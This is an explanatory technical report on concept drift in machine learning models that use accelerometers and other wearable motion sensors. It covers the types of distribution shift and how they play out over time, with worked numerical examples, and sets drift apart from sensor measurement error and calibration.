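# Concept drift in machine learning models that use accelerometers and other wearable sensors

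## How a model turns motion signals into predictions

Concept drift is a change over time in the signals a machine learning model receives, in the correct answers for those signals, or in the relationship between the two. It affects models in smartwatches, fitness bands, phones and medical wearables because the model usually stays the same after release, while the wearers, the way they wear the device, and its hardware and software keep changing. These models use signals from motion sensors to make a prediction, often the name of an activity. Much of the research on them is in activity recognition, which identifies physical activities such as walking, cycling or sitting from sensor signals. The models are mainly used for activity tracking, health monitoring, gait authentication (checking who is carrying a device by how they walk) and controlling powered prostheses.

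### What the sensors measure

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes fixed to the device (x, y and z), in metres per second squared (m/s²) or in g. One g is the acceleration of free fall at the earth's surface, about 9.81 m/s². A gyroscope measures how fast the device turns about each axis, in radians per second. A magnetometer measures the surrounding magnetic field along each axis, in microteslas, and software can use these measurements to work out a compass direction. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is a chip that combines an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and sometimes a magnetometer. Small size and low cost have made these sensors widely available, according to *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (Kok, Hol and Schön, 2017), and most modern smartphones contain them.

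An accelerometer lying still on a table reads 1 g because it measures specific force, which is the device's acceleration minus the acceleration due to gravity. Android's *Sensor types* documentation gives the example of a phone lying flat. The phone's acceleration is 0 and gravity along the upward axis is −9.81 m/s², so the reading is 0 − (−9.81) = +9.81 m/s². Inside a typical chip, a microscopic mass hangs on springs, and a circuit measures how far the mass moves relative to its frame. The table holds up the frame, but only the springs hold up the mass, so the mass sags just as it would if the whole device were accelerating upwards. In free fall, the frame and the mass drop together, the springs relax, and the reading is close to zero.

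A model can also use this constant 1 g to calculate how the device is tilted. If a watch rolls by an angle θ, the axis across the wrist registers g·sin θ, which is 0 when the watch is level, 0.5 g at 30 degrees and 1 g at 90 degrees. *Smartwatch-Based Sitting Time Estimation in Real-World Office Settings* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses this tilt to tell sitting from other postures, since a desk restricts a seated person's arm while a standing person's arm can hang freely. Turning the watch about the vertical doesn't change the gravity reading on any axis, so an accelerometer alone can't measure compass direction. The calculation also requires the arm to be fairly still, because during a run the arm's own acceleration masks gravity.

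A gyroscope adds information about rotation but shortens battery life. *Viveka* (2026) compares the datasheets of typical smartwatch sensors at sampling rates near 50 Hz and finds that the gyroscope draws the most current and the accelerometer the least. This is a good reason to use the accelerometer alone for recordings that run for days or weeks.

### From a stretch of signal to a label

A wristband's accelerometer might take 50 readings a second (50 Hz). In *An Open-Source, Open Data Approach to Activity Classification from Triaxial Accelerometry*, Nikookar, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain, for a chest patch with the same sampling rate, that 50 Hz captures vibrations of up to 25 Hz, half the sampling rate, and that human movement generally stays at or below 20 Hz. Software first cleans the signal, for example by removing frequencies that have little to do with movement. It then cuts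 the signal into windows, short stretches that the model classifies as one unit. A five-second window holds 250 readings on each of three axes, or 750 numbers.

A longer window holds more evidence about what the wearer is doing but makes the device slower to react. *TransfHAR* (2026), a smartwatch system, uses 2.56-second windows that overlap by half. Zhang and Zhang use 30-second windows, which suit a slow-changing activity such as sitting.

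In the older of two approaches, a program reduces each window to features, which are summary numbers that a developer chose in advance. Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables*, give as examples the mean, the variance, the signal's energy, the correlation between axes, and a measure of how widely the signal spreads over frequencies. With a wrist sensor, the mean mostly reflects the tilt of the arm. The variance is small when the arm rests and larger when it swings, and a walker's regular swing concentrates the signal at a few frequencies. A classifier then maps the features to a label. One common classifier is the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

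In the newer approach, a neural network receives the 750 numbers nearly unchanged and learns its own features during training. *WatchHAR* (Yeon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on an Apple Watch with a 50 Hz IMU. An earlier system computed eight statistics for each of nine sensor channels, which took 28.76 milliseconds per window, and passed them to a random forest. The new system only rescaled the raw signal, which took 3 milliseconds, and passed three-second windows to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for short patterns anywhere in its input. The convolutional network's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events that are detected, was 93.5%, against 88.0% for the random forest. The task was easy because this network only decides whether the wearer is doing any activity. A second network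 identifies the activity, and it needs the microphone as well as the motion sensors.

In symbols, a window is a table of numbers **X** with *T* rows, one per time step, and *D* columns, one per sensor axis. For the wristband *T* = 250 and *D* = 3. The model is a function *f* that assigns to each **X** a label *y* from a fixed list, in the notation of Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*. A neural network computes this in two steps. It produces a score *z* for every activity on the list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

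*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

If the model scores walking at 0.91, standing at 0.06 and sitting at 0.03, the device displays "walking". Developers often treat the 0.91 as the model's confidence. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* that such values are often too high, even for wrong answers and for signals unlike any in the training data. For example, a model with no rowing category still labels a window of rowing data as one of its listed activities.

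### Training, freezing and deployment

A model needs training before it can make useful predictions. Developers collect windows whose true labels they know, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The developers keep other labelled windows aside as test data and use them to estimate how well the finished model will do. For example, *CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset from 151 people in Oxfordshire who wore an accelerometer on the wrist during an ordinary day. The accelerometer sampled at 100 Hz, so each ten-second window holds 1,000 readings on each of three axes. The paper uses 618,129 windows from 100 people to build models and 304,070 windows from the other 51 people to test them.

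A random forest using 40 features per window reached an average F1 score of 0.388 on ten categories of everyday activity, and a convolutional network reached 0.485. Smoothing the network's predictions over time raised its score to 0.576. Most errors were confusions among household chores, standing, walking and manual work, which overlap in real life. Accelerometer models can therefore be far from perfect when released, before any drift has occurred.

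Many current models first train on a larger set of recordings without labels. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) used up to 18.2 million hours of recordings from more than 115,000 people to train motion foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that other developers can adapt to particular tasks. These networks learn by solving puzzles made from the signal itself, such as filling in a missing stretch, and need labels only for the last step. This pretraining generally beat training from scratch, though no single type of puzzle worked best on every task.

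After testing, developers convert the model into a format that the device can run, then ship it. Yeon and colleagues converted theirs to Apple's Core ML format and stored each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32, which halved the model's size without reducing accuracy. *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that running the model on the device saves the energy of constant wireless transmission, works without a connection and keeps personal data off the network. After the model ships, it is usually frozen, so its parameters don't change however long people use it. Some systems freeze only part of the model. *TransfHAR* keeps a network of 21.4 million parameters fixed and lets the watch train a small final layer, with 385 parameters for each added activity, on examples that the wearer provides.

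### Why the true label is missing after release

Labels have to come from someone or something that observes the wearer, because people can't reliably read them off the signal. Haresamudram and colleagues note that even experts can have trouble telling squats from walking in an IMU trace, whereas anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog. For their study of sitting, Zhang and Zhang had a researcher accompany each of five office workers and write down the times by hand, for 34 hours in all, because company policy prohibited video. Participants in CAPTURE-24 wore a camera around the neck that took a picture every 20 to 40 seconds, and annotators labelled the recordings from the pictures. Only 2,562 of the 3,883 recorded hours have labels.

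That effort does not scale to a product with millions of owners or to a large health study. According to *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models* (Schönfeldt, Maylor and colleagues, 2025), two camera studies with somewhat over a hundred participants each are the main source of labelled data for checking activity measurements in the British and Chinese biobanks, which cover tens of thousands of people. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025), which identifies people by their gait in a large American health survey, states the consequence directly: "We do not know when NHANES participants are truly walking". Similarly, a company whose watch reports 40 minutes of walking has the signal and the prediction, but almost never knows whether the wearer was actually walking.

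### Signals and labels as a distribution

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a share of the total, and the shares add up to one. For a wearable model, an outcome is a signal paired with its true label. Real windows can take too many values to list, so the table below sorts 1,000 windows into three kinds of signal. Its bottom row follows the proportions in *WearableBridge* (2026), which counts 1,588,369 ten-second wrist windows from everyday life: 79.4% sitting, 11.1% standing, 8.9% walking and 0.6% cycling. The rows above it are invented for illustration.

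| Signal in the window | Sitting | Standing | Walking | Cycling | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly still | 600 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 643 |
| Irregular movement | 190 | 68 | 13 | 3 | 274 |
| Regular swing | 4 | 3 | 75 | 1 | 83 |
| All | 794 | 111 | 89 | 6 | 1,000 |

Each inner cell, divided by 1,000, is a joint probability, written *p*(**X**, *y*). A regular swing together with walking has probability 0.075. Dividing by a row total instead answers the question a model faces, namely which activity is likely given this signal: 75 of the 83 windows with a regular swing are walking, so *p*(walking | regular swing) is about 0.90. Dividing by a column total gives the share of walking windows that show a regular swing, 75 of 89, or about 0.84. The same joint distribution therefore splits in two ways:

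*p*(**X**, *y*) = *p*(**X**) · *p*(*y* | **X**) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(**X** | *y*)

The most accurate rule for this table picks the most common label in each row. It outputs "sitting" for the first two kinds of signal and "walking" for the third. It is right for 600 + 190 + 75 = 865 windows, an accuracy of 86.5%. It never outputs "standing", which lowers accuracy only slightly while standing is rare.

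The same frozen rule is less accurate for a shop assistant who sits for 20% of the time, stands for 50% and walks for 30%. If each activity still produces the same mix of signals as before, the rule correctly labels nearly all of the sitting, 84% of the walking and none of the standing, so its accuracy drops to about 45%. This happens even though the sensor works perfectly and the model has not changed. Without true labels, the developer still has only the figure of 86.5% to go by.

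Accuracy is an average over a distribution, so the accuracy measured before release holds in later use only while new pairs of signals and labels resemble the old ones. Cai and colleagues write this condition as *p*(**X**, *y*) in training ≈ *p*(**X**, *y*) in testing. They call it the simplest setting and say it usually yields high accuracy but does not reflect real use.

Many published accuracy figures come from earlier studies that divided windows between training and test data at random, so the same person appeared in both, and with overlapping windows, even the same seconds of signal did. Avoiding this lowers measured accuracy by ten percentage points on average, according to earlier work that Burzer and colleagues cite. Zhang and Zhang report 95.8% accuracy for sitting, but they split data from five people at random, so the figure gives little indication of how well the method would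 work on a sixth person.

Burzer and colleagues tested 19 models on 29 datasets and found that performance fell by a median of 15.0 points on people who were absent from the training data. The typical spread between network architectures was about a third as large. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026), a model that chose among 16 activities averaged 77.5% accuracy on people it had not trained on, with individual results ranging from 61.9% to 88.7%. Headline figures near 99% are common on the same benchmark. These results compare different people, but a single wearer's signals can also stop resembling the training data over months of wear.

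## What concept drift is, and the kinds of change it covers

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define concept drift formally as a difference between the joint distribution of signals and labels at one time, *p*₀, and at a later time, *p*₁:

*p*₀(**X**, *y*) ≠ *p*₁(**X**, *y*)

This definition covers every possible change, so a developer can't use it to work out what has changed or what to do about it. The joint distribution can be factored into *p*(**X**) and *p*(*y* | **X**), or into *p*(*y*) and *p*(**X** | *y*). These factors are more informative because each can change separately.

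### Which part of the distribution changes

Covariate shift is a change in *p*(**X**), how often each kind of signal occurs, while *p*(*y* | **X**) stays the same. In the earlier table of 1,000 windows, this would change the row totals but not the shares within each row. Suppose the wearer becomes more restless, so that 400 windows are nearly still, 500 show irregular movement and 100 show a regular swing. The frozen rule's accuracy falls from 86.5% to 81%, because irregular movement is the hardest of the three to label. The rule still picks the most common label in every row, so no other rule for these three kinds of signal would do better.

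Label shift is a change in how often each activity occurs, *p*(*y*), while the distribution of signals for each activity, *p*(**X** | *y*), stays the same. For example, the shop assistant who stands for half the day changes the column totals but not the mix of signals within each column.

Real drift is a change in *p*(*y* | **X**), the probability of each label given a signal, and it can change the best decision rule. How often each signal occurs may or may not change too. A small change in *p*(*y* | **X**) can leave the rule intact. If a regular swing indicates walking 85% of the time instead of 90%, "walking" is still the best output. Gama and colleagues note that a model needs to adapt only when a change affects its decisions.

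These categories can overlap. Bayes' rule, *p*(*y* | **X**) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(**X** | *y*) / *p*(**X**), shows that a new *p*(*y*) usually changes *p*(*y* | **X**) as well. For the shop assistant, the most likely label for a nearly still window is standing, not sitting, and standing is also the most likely label for irregular movement. A rule that outputs "standing" for both would be right 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the frozen rule. This label shift therefore causes real drift. It is still useful to name it separately because it is easier to correct. A developer has to estimate the new share of each activity, but not relearn what each activity looks like.

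If every signal could come from only one activity, a label shift would leave *p*(*y* | **X**) unchanged and would also be a covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out this special case. It suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Activity recognition mostly fits label shift because the activity causes the signal, as when walking makes the wrist swing.

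Pure covariate shift is therefore harder to find in wearable data than its frequent mention suggests. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025) gives the example of older adults walking more slowly than younger ones. This is covariate shift only if no other activity produces the same signals as slow walking. If someone moving irregularly at a desk produces similar signals, those signals are more likely to indicate walking in older adults than in younger ones, so *p*(*y* | **X**) has changed too. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that *p*(**X**) and *p*(*y* | **X**) change together in many real applications.

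### Conflicting names

Researchers use "concept drift" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it means any change in the joint distribution. Gama and colleagues, *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) all define it this way. In the narrow sense, it means only real drift. *When to Retrain* (2026), for example, defines it as "a change over time in *P*(*y* | *x*)". Lu and colleagues use the broad sense because a growing number of publications do, but they acknowledge an older scheme in which concept drift is one kind of "dataset shift", alongside covariate shift and label shift. The rest of this report uses "concept drift" in the broad sense and calls the narrow sense "real drift".

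The names of the individual types vary as well. Webb and colleagues call real drift "class drift", while the term in the textbook is "concept shift". Covariate shift is often called "virtual drift", but Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings of that term. One is a change in the decision boundary, and another is a change that doesn't affect the target concept.

Activity recognition researchers also use these terms loosely. Balditsyn and colleagues left running out of a model's training data, then tested the model on running and called this label shift. They used "covariate shift" for a test on a person the model had not been trained on. Under the definitions above, the first test introduces a new label, and the second could involve any of the factors, because two people can produce different signals for the same activity. Papers that use the same term may therefore describe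 different tests, and their formulas or test data are a better guide to what was tested than their terminology.

### A worked example

Suppose a watch distinguishes walking from running with a single feature, the strength of the movement in a window. The feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 g for walking and 0.50 g for running, and a standard deviation of 0.05 g for both. The frozen model outputs "running" when the feature is above 0.40 g.

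The threshold lies two standard deviations from each mean. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.3% of the time, and equally often falls that far below it. The model therefore mislabels 2.3% of walking windows and 2.3% of running windows.

Both means then fall by 0.05 g, perhaps because the wearer has developed a gentler arm swing. The running mean, now 0.45 g, is only one standard deviation above the threshold, so the model misses 15.9% of running. The walking mean is three standard deviations below the threshold, so the model almost never mistakes walking for running. If *r* is the share of windows that are running, the total error is:

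error = *r* · (share of running missed) + (1 − *r*) · (share of walking mislabelled)

| Means (walking, running) | Running as a share of all windows | Threshold | Walking mislabelled | Running missed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 g, 0.50 g | 50% | 0.40 g | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.30 g, 0.50 g | 80% | 0.40 g | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 g, 0.45 g | 50% | 0.40 g | 0.1% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
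| 0.25 g, 0.45 g | 80% | 0.40 g | 0.1% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| 0.25 g, 0.45 g | 50% or 80% | 0.35 g | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The fall in the means is real drift because the same reading now indicates a different activity. If the activities are equally common, a reading of 0.37 g came from running 8% of the time before the fall and comes from running 83% of the time after it. The frozen model still labels that reading "walking".

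The rise in running from 50% to 80% of windows is label shift. On its own, it leaves the total error at 2.3%, because the original threshold is equally accurate for both activities. After the means fall, the same label shift adds 4.7 percentage points to the error, because running is now the activity the model often misses.

A threshold of 0.35 g restores the original error whatever share of the windows is running. When running makes up 80% of windows, a borderline reading is more likely to be running, so lowering the threshold further, to about 0.33 g, reduces the error to 1.7%. The label shift therefore also changes the best threshold, but by much less than the fall in the means does. A sensor that began to read 0.05 g too low on this feature would produce the same numbers with no change in how the wearer moves, so the figures alone can't distinguish a change in behaviour from measurement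 error.

### When covariate shift does no harm

Under pure covariate shift, each signal still indicates the same activity, so retraining cannot improve a model that already makes the best decision for every kind of signal it receives. The model's average accuracy may still fall, as it did for the restless wearer, or rise. For example, if almost all the windows in the earlier table were nearly still, the frozen rule would be right about 93% of the time.

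Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared changes in the inputs with changes in the rule linking inputs to labels, using synthetic streams of 20,000 examples that changed at the halfway point. When only the inputs changed, a model left alone was 89.4% accurate, and retraining it with 2,000 labels raised this to 89.6%. When the rule changed instead, a model left alone was 60.4% accurate on one stream, and retraining raised this to 86.2%. These streams are much simpler than motion data, but they show why a change in the signals isn't by itself a reason to retrain.

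Covariate shift harms a model when it brings in signals the model never learned to label well. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days. Cars in the snow should still be labelled as cars, but the detector's training data included none. Similarly, a model trained on treadmill running might fail to recognise running on a steep trail, even if no other activity produces the same signals.

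A common correction is to retrain on the old data, giving more weight to the kinds of signal that have become more frequent. *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns that this works only if every kind of signal the model later encounters had some chance of appearing in the training data. If the trail signals were absent from that data, there is nothing to reweight, and the developer has to collect new recordings.

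### How drift unfolds over time

Drift also varies in its timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes each drift by its start, its end and its width, which is the time between them. Sudden drift has a width of zero. Gama and colleagues give the example of a factory replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Moving a watch to the other wrist could also cause sudden drift.

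In incremental drift, the distribution passes through intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate, with the new one becoming more common until it replaces the old one. For example, a wearer might use a looser strap one day a week, then three, and finally every day.

The worked example shows why the last two patterns need different treatment. Suppose the means take 50 days to fall by 0.05 g, and walking and running are equally common. If the drift is incremental, both means have fallen by 0.025 g by day 25. The old threshold gives an error of 3.7%, and a threshold of 0.375 g would bring it back to 2.3%. If the drift is gradual, around day 25 half the days follow the old distribution and half follow the new one. The old threshold gives an average error of 5.1%, and the best single threshold only reduces this to 3.7%. Restoring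 2.3% would require two thresholds and a way to tell which distribution each day follows.

Authors don't agree on these names either. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) treats "incremental" and "gradual" as two words for any slow change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) separates them by whether a distinct boundary exists between the old and new concepts. Webb and colleagues call the alternating pattern "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any change that proceeds in small steps. In their formula for probabilistic drift, the distribution at time *t* is a mixture:

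*pₜ* = (1 − *fₜ*) · *p*(old) + *fₜ* · *p*(new)

Here *fₜ* rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. It is 0.5 on day 25 of the strap example.

In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, for example at weekends or in winter. Lu and colleagues note that research on recurring drift focuses on finding the best match among earlier concepts, so that a system can reuse what it learned. A watch could store one threshold for winter and another for summer. Webb and colleagues call the drift cyclical when the concepts return in a fixed order, which can make the next change predictable.

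A single odd reading, such as one caused by a knock against a door frame, is an outlier, not drift. Webb and colleagues call a longer but still temporary change, such as a weekend of skiing, "blip drift" and report that researchers disagree about whether it counts as drift. A model that adapts to the skiing may be less accurate when the wearer returns to their usual activities if nothing restores its old settings.

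Time scale matters especially for wearables. In an example from Webb and colleagues, two people alternate between exercise and rest, and each transition in their vital signs counts as a drift. By that standard, an activity recognition model would encounter drift every time its wearer stood up. A useful reference period must cover the wearer's ordinary routine, which for most people means at least a week, because weekdays and weekends differ. Webb and colleagues set no general minimum for how long a concept must stay stable, since the right value depends on the application.

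### Four harder cases

A wearer who limps after a knee injury still walks, but *p*(**X** | walking) has changed, so this isn't label shift. It is real drift if the limp produces irregular movement that used to come mostly from sitting, and walking becomes the most likely label for that movement. If the limp instead produces a pattern that no activity produced before, the change resembles covariate shift, because familiar signals still indicate the same activities. The model may still fail in this case because it never learned the new pattern.

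The limp probably has little effect on the signals from typing or driving. Webb and colleagues call real drift that affects only some kinds of signal "subconcept drift" and note that its extent determines how much of a model needs updating. The drift may reverse incrementally as the knee heals.

A winter coat could cushion the watch or push it along the arm, so that the same arm swing produces a different signal. The coat is a hidden variable because it affects the signal but isn't one of the model's inputs. Even if a given signal indicates the same activity in January as in March when the coat is on, and likewise when it is off, the overall relationship between signals and activities can still change because the wearer has the coat on more often in January. If the model also received a reliable indication of whether the coat was on, the same change would be covariate shift. Whether a change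 counts as real drift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

Cold weather may also lead people to run less, which adds label shift. The weather is then what Barboza and colleagues call a "confounder", a variable that influences both an input and the label. When the distribution of a confounder changes, the observed link between input and label can change even though the process that produces the label hasn't. Their example is a treatment that doctors give mainly to severely ill patients. If severe illness becomes more common, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

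When someone takes up e-scooter riding, their sensor data starts to include an activity the model wasn't trained to recognize. Webb and colleagues call this "novel class appearance". The new label's probability rises from zero, so *p*(*y*) changes, as it does in label shift, but the usual corrections for label shift don't apply. For example, the method in *Environment and Distribution Shift* estimates the new share of each activity from the model's predictions, and it requires that later data contain only categories from training.

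As in the rowing example, the model will assign the ride one of its existing labels, perhaps standing, since the rider's arms barely move. Adjusting thresholds cannot make a frozen model output "e-scooter", so the developer has to add the label and collect examples of it. If the product only needs to separate active from inactive time, however, e-scooter riding falls under an existing label and the model needs no new one.

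In the fourth case, the definition of the label changes while the wearer and the watch stay the same. Suppose a clinic counts a minute as moderate activity when the average movement exceeds 0.10 g, and then lowers the limit to 0.08 g. Every minute between the two values is now labelled moderate, although the signals have not changed. This is real drift with *p*(**X**) unchanged, which Webb and colleagues call "pure class drift". *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the similar example of a change in the diagnostic criteria for mental illness.

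Barboza and colleagues explain that a change in how labels arise leaves the inputs unchanged when the label has no effect on them. Running changes how a wrist moves, but the clinic's definition doesn't, so unlabelled signals can't reveal the new limit. The clinic knows what it changed, however, and *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) analyses this kind of known change in the rule directly instead of trying to infer drift from later data. If the clinic has kept the movement values, it can relabel its old recordings without observing anyone again.

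### Drift over time and the gap on the first day

A model can perform poorly from the moment someone puts on a watch, either because its training data came from a laboratory rather than daily life or because it came from people who move differently. The joint distribution in use then differs from the one in training, but it has not changed since the wearer started, so this is a first-day gap rather than drift. The two can involve the same factors, and researchers often describe both as "distribution shift". A first-day gap calls for better training data or an initial adjustment to the wearer, while drift requires continued checks after that adjustment.

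For instance, a model might be 94% accurate on its developers' test data, 82% accurate in a wearer's first week and 80% accurate six months later. Of the total loss of 14 percentage points, 12 were already there in the first week and only two developed over time. Comparing the six-month figure with the developers' test result would therefore greatly overstate the effect of drift.

Many of the performance losses reported for activity recognition models exist from the first day of use. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites earlier studies in which performance dropped by up to about 40% on unfamiliar users or datasets. It also describes a more controlled comparison that isolates the effect of phone position by keeping the people, the device and the recording procedure the same. Neither kind of comparison measures how a model's accuracy changes as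 a person continues to use it.

Recordings from different years aren't enough by themselves to identify concept drift. For *EmoPhone* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues collected phone and Fitbit data from students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and asked them several times a day how they felt. They trained models to predict whether answers about mood, stress and two other states would be high or low. They scored the models by the probability of ranking a random high answer above a random low one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best models averaged 0.598 on later answers from people in the training data, 0.568 on new people from the same year, and 0.542 on data from a different year.

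Zhang and colleagues say the comparison behind the drop from 0.568 to 0.542 doesn't isolate drift over time. Only 14 of the 282 students took part in more than one year, and the questionnaires, devices and study procedures also differed.

The same caution applies to what looks like real drift in their data. Among students who slept for similar lengths of time, those in 2021 reported a pleasant mood 20 to 25 percentage points more often than those in 2022. This has the form of a change in *p*(*y* | **X**). But mostly different people answered in the two years, and the link between signals and feelings also varied widely among students within a single year, so the result doesn't show that the link changed for any one student.

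Testing a model long after training has the same limitation if more than the date changes. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) retested frozen models for smartphone sensor data 34 months after the training data was collected. The retest also used a newer phone and a person who was not in the training data, so the result combines the effects of all three differences.

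To measure a loss of accuracy over time, researchers need to know how accurate the same frozen model was earlier on comparable data. Ideally, the early and late recordings come from the same people and use the same labelling method. If the question is whether the wearers have changed, the device and its placement should stay the same too. Researchers should also report accuracy for each activity separately, because a change in the mix of activities can look like a decline in accuracy. In the worked example, two tests after the fall in the means could give errors of 8.0% and 12.7% because the second included more running, even though the error rates for walking and for running were the same in both. The higher error reflects label shift if the wearer has begun to run more in daily life, but it reflects only the study's design if the researchers scheduled more running in the second test.

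## How drift differs from measurement error

Measurement error is the difference between a sensor's reading and the true value of the physical quantity at the same moment. Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between the readings and the labels. A model can therefore receive wrong readings for years without concept drift, or lose accuracy to concept drift while its sensor works perfectly.

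### The sensor equation

For one axis of an accelerometer, a simple equation links the reported value *v* to the true value *s*:

*v* = *k* · *s* + *b* + *h* · (*T* − *T*₀) + *e*

Here *k* is the gain, *b* the offset, *T* the temperature, *T*₀ a reference temperature, *h* the change in the reading per degree, and *e* the noise. In a perfect sensor, *k* is 1 and *b*, *h* and *e* are zero. If an axis has a gain of 1.01, an offset of 0.030 g and an *h* of 0.002 g per °C, and is 5 °C warmer than the reference, it reads a true 1 g as 1.010 + 0.030 + 0.010 = 1.050 g, plus or minus noise.

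A gain error grows with acceleration. With a gain of 1.02, an accelerometer axis reads 0.02 g too high at 1 g and 0.10 g too high at 5 g. *Dynamic Multi-Axis Calibration of MEMS Accelerometers for Sensitivity and Linearity Assessment* (2025) tested chips from a single production batch and concluded that using one gain value for all of them would carry an uncertainty of about 2%.

The offset, also called bias, adds the same amount to every reading. Giermann, Willemsen and Blankenbach (2025), in *Structural Monitoring Without a Budget*, calibrated 50 cheap MPU-9250 motion chips and found that most offsets lay within 0.7 m/s² of zero, or about 71 thousandths of a g (71 mg). On a level axis, an offset of 71 mg looks the same as a tilt of 4 degrees.

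Temperature affects the readings because it changes the mechanical properties of the chip's microscopic parts. Giermann and colleagues tested their sensors in a climate chamber at −20 to 50 °C and estimated a maximum effect of 0.4 m/s², or 41 mg. The straight line in the equation is only an approximation, since in these chips the effect changed sign at a sensor temperature of about 20 °C, and readings at the same temperature differed between warming and cooling. A straight line works better over the narrower range of temperatures at a wearer's wrist.

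Noise varies from one reading to the next. The level Giermann and colleagues measured on the two better axes amounts to about 2.3 mg per reading at 50 Hz. Averaging the 250 readings in a five-second window reduces this noise by a factor of about 16 but does not change the offset.

The equation treats each axis separately. In real chips the three axes aren't perfectly perpendicular, so each one also picks up a little of the acceleration along the others. Fuller models replace the three gains with a 3 × 3 matrix to account for this.

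### Two meanings of "drift"

Engineers use "drift" for a measurement error that changes with time or temperature, which this report calls sensor drift. In the equation, *b* or *k* slowly changes, or *T* moves away from *T*₀. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) includes miscalibration, temperature effects and disturbances at switch-on in the offset. It says engineers usually model the offset as a random walk, a quantity that changes in small, unpredictable steps. Machine learning researchers use "drift" for a change in the data, whatever its cause.

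The terms "sensor drift" and "concept drift" overlap. In *What changes after deployment?*, a survey of learning on very small devices, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) give a pressure sensor whose measurements drift with the environment as a typical case of concept drift. This fits the broad definition because the distribution of the sensor's readings changes even if the actual pressures don't.

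Research on motion sensors also uses "drift" in two other ways. In navigation, software adds up acceleration over time to estimate position, and "drift" often means the growing position error. An accelerometer offset of 10 mg puts the estimate about 5 metres out after 10 seconds. Activity recognition models rarely calculate position, so this error seldom affects them. *Motion-Driven Automatic IMU Orientation Calibration via SO(3) Pattern Alignment* (Sarker and Asbeck, 2026) describes a sensor's orientation as drifting when the sensor slips on the body. This is placement shift, and the readings can be accurate throughout.

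### When error becomes concept drift

The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No concept drift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement error** | The sensor reads 50 mg too high, and did so when the training data was collected | The sensor's offset grows from 0 to 50 mg after release |
| **No measurement error** | The sensor is accurate, and the wearer moves as before | The sensor is accurate, but the wearer's gait changes after an injury |

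The top left case does little harm because the model learned from readings with the same error. In the earlier example of walking and running, if the watch had always read 0.05 g too low, the model would have learned a threshold of 0.35 g instead of 0.40 g and been just as accurate.

Suppose the wearer replaces that watch with one that has no error. The readings rise by 0.05 g, but the threshold stays at 0.35 g. The model now mislabels 15.9% of walking as running, and if the two activities are equally common, its total error rate rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. The better sensor makes the model worse because a frozen model's accuracy depends on the sensor error staying the same as in training, not on it being small.

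A sensor's error can stop matching the training data when the chip's offset or gain changes with age, when the temperature moves outside its usual range, or when a device with a different offset and gain replaces the original. Temperature changes don't always cause concept drift. A watch that warms up on the wrist every morning has sensor drift, but if the watches that supplied the training data warmed up in the same way, the distribution over a whole day is unchanged. If all the training data came from heated rooms, a first winter outdoors would change the distribution.

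Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, added random noise, brief spikes and a slowly accumulating calibration error to sensor data to compare their effects on frozen models. The accumulating error did by far the most damage. The data covered blood glucose, air quality and building energy, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to accelerometers, but the mechanism does, because a frozen model can't adjust to a systematic error that keeps growing.

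### Correcting an accelerometer against gravity

An accelerometer at rest should measure exactly 1 g in total, whichever way it faces. The traditional calibration method uses this by placing each axis first upwards and then downwards. Łuczak, Zams and colleagues (2022), in *Tilt Sensor with Recalibration Feature Based on MEMS Accelerometer*, give the formulas:

offset = (highest reading + lowest reading) / 2

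gain = (highest reading − lowest reading) / 2

If an axis reads 1.05 g pointing up and −0.95 g pointing down, its offset is 0.05 g and its gain is 1. Checking all three axes this way takes six careful placements per device, which is impractical for thousands of devices and impossible for old recordings whose devices no longer exist.

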